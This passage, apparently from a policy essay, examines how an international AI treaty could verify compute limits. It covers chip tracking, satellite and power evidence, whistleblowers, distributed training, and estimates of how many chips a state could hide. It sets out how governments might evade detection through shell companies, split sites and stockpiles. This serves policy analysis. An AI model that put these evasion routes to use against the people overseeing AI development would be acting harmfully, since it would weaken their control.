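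The gap between weeks and decades should be interpreted with caution because the shorter estimates describe specific, limited cuts, while the longer ones assume that the strongest governments cooperate and keep cooperating. Those governments could also get a long delay without inspecting any training runs if they agreed to a much larger tax or a permanent limit on chip production.

Whatever the size of the cut, formal rules still have the advantage that they can target particular uses. A government can allow a hospital's model and forbid a more dangerous one on identical chips, whereas a chip tax or a refused permit affects both. The same delay would therefore do less harm to useful work. But officials must be able to tell the two uses apart, which gets harder as general-purpose models get better at AI research.

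Most of a treaty's economic cost would probably come from this lost progress rather than from inspectors' salaries. The largest cloud companies are investing partly because they expect models to keep improving. If governments suddenly banned larger models, some of that investment would lose much of its value, and the companies would fight the ban as hard as they could.

### Would this create a surveillance state?

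After the AI Futures Project published Plan A, several critics called its chip rules Orwellian or compared them to a "global panopticon", a prison in which guards can watch everyone. They worried that governments would use the danger of AI as an excuse to monitor people and expand their power.

Alexander replied that governments already regulate many ordinary products this way. His main comparison is with controlled medicines such as Xanax. In the United States, factories and pharmacies that handle them must register and accept inspections, and pharmacists record sales in a database. Doctors and patients find the rules very annoying and sometimes face shortages, but most people hardly notice the rules. Chip makers should be easier to inspect because they are larger and there are far fewer of them.

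Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent and move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for burdensome regulation. A chip expert consulted by the blog guessed a move from the 20th to the 95th. Ordinary phones and laptops would be exempt, because training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to limit it or require chips that cannot train AI. Astral Codex Ten estimates that production would reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

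The comparison convincingly answers the fear that officials would search people's laptops, but it is less convincing about the powers Plan A would give governments over AI companies. The United States and China would eventually be able to halt work in each other's data centres at any time, whereas drug inspectors cannot shut down pharmacies in other countries. A government could misuse that power against a company or a political opponent without monitoring the general public.

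Alexander concedes that Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom. He also worries that a government might adopt the ban without the rules meant to spread power, such as the duty to publish algorithms. He considers this separate from surveillance, but it supports the critics' broader concern that a government could keep only the parts of the plan that suited it.

His argument also doesn't justify MIRI's draft, which would go much further by interviewing researchers and banning some teaching and publication. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their main reply is that superintelligence could give unlimited power to a handful of people, so preventing it would reduce the risk of tyranny overall.

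That reply depends on superintelligence being close. If it is, a few company leaders with a decisive advantage would be a greater threat than chip inspectors. If it is far away or impossible, the treaty would create new powers to prevent a danger that did not exist. A time limit on the powers, with a public vote to renew them, would reduce the harm if the assumption were wrong, but it would also give companies regular opportunities to lobby for the powers to end.

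### Keeping the option open

Governments can put off deciding whether to restrict AI, but restricting it may be harder later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines 15 developments that could remove the option. It classes five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

One problem is that a treaty can work only if governments know where most large groups of chips are, and chips are spreading to more countries and smaller owners. Most computing power is still in a few large data centres, but Barnett points out that the absolute number of untracked chips also matters. Even if only 1 per cent of the world's chips were untracked, that could eventually be enough for a dangerous training run.

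Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for such a training run, and Barnett thinks this is almost impossible to reverse. He also worries that training could be spread across many small sites, each below the monitoring threshold.

Compute governance would have to change most if someone trained a dangerous model before the rules existed, because governments would then have to control the use of even small groups of chips. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running the finished model might take only a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

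Political changes could also close off the option. People may come to depend on AI, AI companies may gain more influence, and a war between the United States and China would make inspections unthinkable. Barnett thinks a refusal to accept inspections can be reversed, because leaders can change their minds if they become worried enough.

He therefore wants governments to track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring technology and require companies to report their capabilities. He would encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. These measures would cost much less than stopping AI development and would be useful even for a government that only wanted to slow or steer it.

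The argument is strongest for algorithms and finished models, which cannot be taken back. It is less useful for deciding when to act because, as Barnett accepts, nobody can identify the point of no return. The same reasoning would have supported acting two years ago and could support it two years from now. But registering large clusters is a small enough burden that a government could reasonably do it without knowing where that point lies.

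Informal methods could make such a register easier or harder to build. A moderate chip tax would help, because tax officials would need to know who had bought the chips. A very high tax could undo this benefit by encouraging smuggling.

Local bans on data centres probably make future monitoring harder, because developers respond by spreading chips across more places. A national ban that stopped all data centre growth would lead to less spreading within the country but might send more chips abroad.

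Export controls on chip-making equipment fit Barnett's advice because they keep production in a few places that inspectors could monitor. Controls on finished chips have mixed effects. They limit how many chips reach a country that might refuse inspections, but smuggled chips leave no reliable record, and a separate Chinese supply chain would be harder to monitor. Threats of force are worse, because they encourage secrecy and make access harder to negotiate.

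A private buyer that hid its chips would create the kind of untracked stockpile that Barnett fears, but chips held in a declared warehouse, with published serial numbers and regular inspections, would be easy to bring under a treaty.

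## Finding hidden chips and data centres

If governments limited AI training, anyone who kept training in secret could overtake those who obeyed. Governments would need to find undeclared computing power. Honest countries would also need to show that they were hiding nothing, which may be harder. Barnett points out that a state with no secret AI project may still refuse to let inspectors into its military data centres.

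In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) review ways to find hidden chips and data centres, assuming the suspected cheat is a well-funded state. They recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make AI chips, but there are about 500 data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, according to an estimate they cite. Most data centres have no AI chips, so inspectors searching for buildings would often go to the wrong place.

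### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors can use production records to calculate how many chips are missing, by taking the number the plants have made and subtracting those that owners have declared and those known to be scrapped. This method can detect even one missing chip, because inspectors would find a serial number that was unaccounted for.

The main weakness of chip tracking is that a buyer can give a false name. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei used shell companies to order over two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that go into processors. TSMC made the dies, so a count of its output would have included them but listed the wrong owners. Huawei also stockpiled a year's worth of high-bandwidth memory after American plans to restrict it leaked almost six months early. A government that expected limits on AI might stockpile chips in the same way, so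 tracking should start well before any agreement takes effect.

Chips that buyers already have are harder to trace than new ones. Owners may have resold or scrapped them without telling the manufacturer, and smuggled chips leave no formal record.

Customs and purchasing records can reveal very small quantities of chips. C4ADS is a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. In September, C4ADS (2026) also described 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

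At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, the two findings add up to roughly 500 chips. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Trade records can therefore reveal an order small enough to fit in a few cabinets and still miss nearly all smuggled chips. Governments should be able to find more than outside researchers because they can demand bank records and company accounts.

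Even when chip imports are very large, it may be unclear who controls the chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for smuggling, imported $4.6 billion of hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS found that the company had a network of owners with possible ties to China.

### What shows outside a building

Satellite images work best for large sites. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts of power, so one with 100,000 would need about 120. Epoch AI's public tracker finds sites above roughly 100 megawatts fairly well but smaller ones poorly. Intelligence agencies have better images, but they also have difficulty identifying small data centres, which look like many other buildings.

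Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so cooling equipment and warm roofs are further signs of a hidden data centre. Factories, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres also use a lot of power, so they could raise false alarms. Some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, which might look different from outside, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could hide the difference.

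Electricity records have a similar limit. Six megawatts is about what 5,500 American homes use, too little to stand out on a national grid. A rival would surely notice a much larger project, such as the 7.4-gigawatt centralised national training run considered in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. That is about seven times the power of the largest data centre now operating, though Epoch AI thinks the American government could supply it without great difficulty. Meter readings also miss sites that generate their own power, and they become less useful as chips improve, because computing power per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year.

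Network traffic can reveal clusters that train a model together over long distances. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for patterns of data transfer typical of such training, though he warns that a competent adversary might defeat them. Large companies also move huge amounts of data between sites for ordinary reasons. A single isolated site would produce no such traffic however large it was, so there is no size, in megawatts or chips, above which this method would detect every site.

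### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors can count individual chips, set up cameras and return later to check whether any chips are missing. This is the most reliable way to check a known site, and Scher and Thiergart note that it needs no new technology, but it does not help inspectors find sites they don't know about.

Chips could also report their location. Servers around the world would send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. The chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another device nearer to the server could reply in the chip's place, so the method needs chips that resist tampering.

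An owner could also declare every chip but still misuse some of them. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips have done and inspectors rerun samples of that work to check the record. The owner must show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The reruns require a computer that both sides trust with secret code, and no such computer exists yet.

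Whistleblowers can reveal a project of any size, because the chance of a report depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that nobody reports it for a year is 0.995^500, or about 8 per cent. With 50 people, it is 78 per cent. Real insiders do not act independently, since a government can select loyal staff and frighten the rest. Some reports will also be false. Barnett also notes that few researchers can advance the frontier, so other countries might notice if several of them stopped publishing and disappeared from public view. This clue will weaken if AI systems do much of the research and secret projects need fewer people.

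Intelligence agencies can combine these clues with intercepted messages and human sources. They can find unregistered chips and data centres, but they also make mistakes, and a government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing a source.

Several weak detection methods can work well together. If three independent methods each miss a hidden project half the time, all three will miss it only one time in eight. The benefit is smaller when one deception defeats several methods, such as a false buyer's name that appears in both factory and customs records.

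### What the missing chips could train

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Giant data centres would be easy to find, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the rest.

If the world holds *N* chips and a share *u* is missing, the largest training run the missing chips could support is

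operations = *u* × *N* × *r* × *t*

where *r* is the number of useful operations a chip performs each second and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 gives an *N* of 15 million H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about 10^15 useful operations a second in efficient training. The table uses a run of 100 days and assumes that *N* grows 2.6-fold a year.

| Start of year | World total, H100-equivalents | Missing, at 1.5% | Operations in 100 days | Share to track so that only 225,000 are missing |
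|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15 million | 225,000 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 98.5% |
| 2027 | 39 million | 585,000 | 5.1 × 10^27 | 99.4% |
| 2028 | 101 million | 1.5 million | 1.3 × 10^28 | 99.8% |
| 2029 | 264 million | 4.0 million | 3.4 × 10^28 | 99.9% |

The chips missing in early 2026 could have supported a training run about 650 times as large as the one that produced DeepSeek-V3. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every missing chip was in one project with good connections between the chips. Many would instead belong to small companies and universities that had not filled in a form.

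Every percentage in the table depends on the total stock of AI chips, which is uncertain. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million by the end of 2025, or 18.9 million in those two countries alone. These chips vary widely in power, so the figure can't be converted directly into H100-equivalents. Inspectors who underestimated the total by 5 per cent could overlook several hundred thousand chips without finding a gap in their accounts.

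Growth in *N* matters most before tracking begins. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the missing stock would stop growing. The 225,000 chips missing in 2026 would be less than 0.1 per cent of the world's total by 2029, and many would wear out over the following years. If 1.5 per cent of new chips kept disappearing, the hidden stock would grow as fast as the legal one. Legal projects together would still have about 66 times as much compute as hidden ones, but this would be less reassuring if any project with a few million chips could build something catastrophic than if the danger came from legal projects falling behind.

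Small gaps also matter inside declared data centres. If inspectors could explain 98 per cent of the working time of 500,000 H100s, the unexplained 2 per cent would equal 10,000 chips running continuously. In 100 days, that many chips could perform 9 × 10^25 operations, almost 90 times MIRI's proposed limit for a new model. About 120 H100s could reach the limit in the same time, and no count of the world's chips will be accurate enough to rule out a group that small. Enforcing a very low limit therefore requires research restrictions and information from insiders as well as chip accounting.

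The figure of 98.5 per cent may be optimistic, given the smuggling figures. On Epoch AI's central estimate, about 360,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents in China appear in no indictment or press investigation. If governments traced 98.5 per cent of a world total of 15 million, only 225,000 would be missing. Governments with access to company records could trace more of the smuggled chips, and a cooperative Chinese government could find and declare them. An uncooperative one would start with a hidden supply that it had not had to organise.

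### Many small sites and better algorithms

In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every small batch of data, which requires very fast connections. Distributed training lets separate sites train copies of the same model and combine their progress less often, so slower connections are enough. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, but it had fast links between them.

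Scher and Thiergart consider a training run that needs 100,000 H100s. If the chips were in a single building, a satellite search could find it. If they were spread over 20 sites, each site would need only about 6 megawatts. They guess that this might make the run 30 per cent more expensive, which a state determined to cheat could easily afford. Most of the evidence they had in 2024 came from small experiments, so the extra cost at that scale was uncertain. In his newsletter *Import AI 398*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) described further progress by Google DeepMind. He expected distributed training to become common by default, despite the problems it would create for AI policy.

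More sites also give investigators more chances to find one. If each of 20 sites had a 5 per cent chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, investigators would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. Staff, deliveries or payments at that site might then lead them to the others. Distributed training therefore weakens satellite and electricity evidence much more than it weakens evidence from chip records and people.

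Better algorithms reduce the power a training run needs, even on the same chips. If methods improve threefold a year, a run that needs 120 megawatts today would need 40 after one year and about 4 after three. If they improve tenfold a year, it would need about 1 megawatt after two years. By then one site could do the work that takes 20 sites today, and nobody would need distributed training to escape notice.

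These figures are for matching a fixed level of capability. Developers with more chips can use the same improvements, so they would normally stay ahead of a small secret project. That helps a government that wants to keep its lead, but does little for one that wants to prevent anyone from reaching a dangerous level of capability.

Inspectors could respond by monitoring smaller clusters. Another option, which Barnett mentions, is to limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, since large models need a lot of it. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting connection speeds in declared data centres by dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

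### How much could a state hide?

The AI Futures Project estimated how much compute China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before Plan A took effect. It assumed that China's effort was competent and that the United States competently carried out its side of the plan. In the median estimate, China could acquire about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI compute. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an 80 per cent confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent and a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

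The two medians imply a world total of about 300 million, which the recent trend would reach in early 2029. The missing 1.5 per cent in Astral Codex Ten's account is therefore close to the worst case in this range. The estimate covers chips China could gather "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", though American officials might still have strong suspicions. The project thinks an American effort could hide a similar share, but studied that possibility less closely.

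Members of the project have given two different estimates of the resulting risk. One is a 10 per cent chance that such a secret developer would produce AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being caught. This estimate comes from the project's model, which assumes that the developer has about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the agreement and that monitors would stop it from using the best legal AI systems for its research.

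The other figure is a 20 per cent chance that a secret project overtakes the legal ones, or comes close enough to force governments to respond. This is one member's overall judgement, and it is higher partly because it includes projects that are detected. It also seems to allow for neither country trying, whereas the 10 per cent figure assumes that a secret project exists. If both figures assumed this, they might differ by more than a factor of two. Both are well below the group's 50 per cent estimate of the risk that the agreement itself fails.

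One reader asked why a secret effort would need more than a decade to do what leading companies were about to do in a year. The project replied that compute drives progress and the secret effort would have very little. If a thirtieth of the compute makes research ten times slower, research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.68. That is plausible if experiments are the bottleneck. But if small groups can find important improvements with few chips, as Barnett's earlier study suggests, the secret effort could succeed much sooner.

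Plan A would also help the secret project by publishing legal developers' research. A member of the AI Futures Project estimates that secret projects could use about 38 per cent of these developers' progress if all their research were published, and about 7 per cent if governments guarded algorithms as closely as possible.

A commenter argued that 1.5 million H100s would be ample for a much more efficient kind of AI, since by some estimates one H100 performs about as many operations a second as a human brain. The project replied that sudden breakthroughs on small amounts of hardware have been rare, and that people have tried for years to copy the brain's design without success. This is a reasonable argument that such a breakthrough is unlikely, but it would be little help if someone made one.

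The most damaging criticism, made by Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that both countries would have to trust each other's first declaration of what they owned, as well as the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules for settling disputes. Plan A needs declarations covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute. Friedman writes that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist, and work on some of them is behind schedule or has not begun.

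A mistake in the first declaration would affect every later calculation, and better monitoring of new chips would not correct it. The AI Futures Project says that its estimates are very uncertain and that members of its team had different intuitions about secret projects. It expects future technology, including reliable lie detectors, to help rule out such projects by 2040. Without that technology, governments would have to tolerate more doubt for longer.

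### The records that informal methods leave

A moderate chip tax would give investigators a second count of chips to compare with the manufacturers' records. A refund for chips installed in declared data centres would give owners a reason to register them.

Chips that a private buyer stores in a warehouse are unusually hard to find from outside because they use almost no power, give off no heat and send no data. Only sales records, insiders or an inspection would reveal them.

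Fights over data centres have mixed effects on detection. Officials learn from permit and grid connection applications where a site will be and how much power it will use. But if developers respond to a refusal by building smaller sites with their own generators, they leave less evidence.

Export licences record who buys chips. Scher and Thiergart favour strict export controls because they keep chips in fewer countries. However, some chips have already been smuggled, and the records don't include those sales.

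Threats of force are the least helpful to investigators, because they could lead governments to put AI data centres inside military bases. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting them on sensitive military sites because inspectors would struggle to get in.
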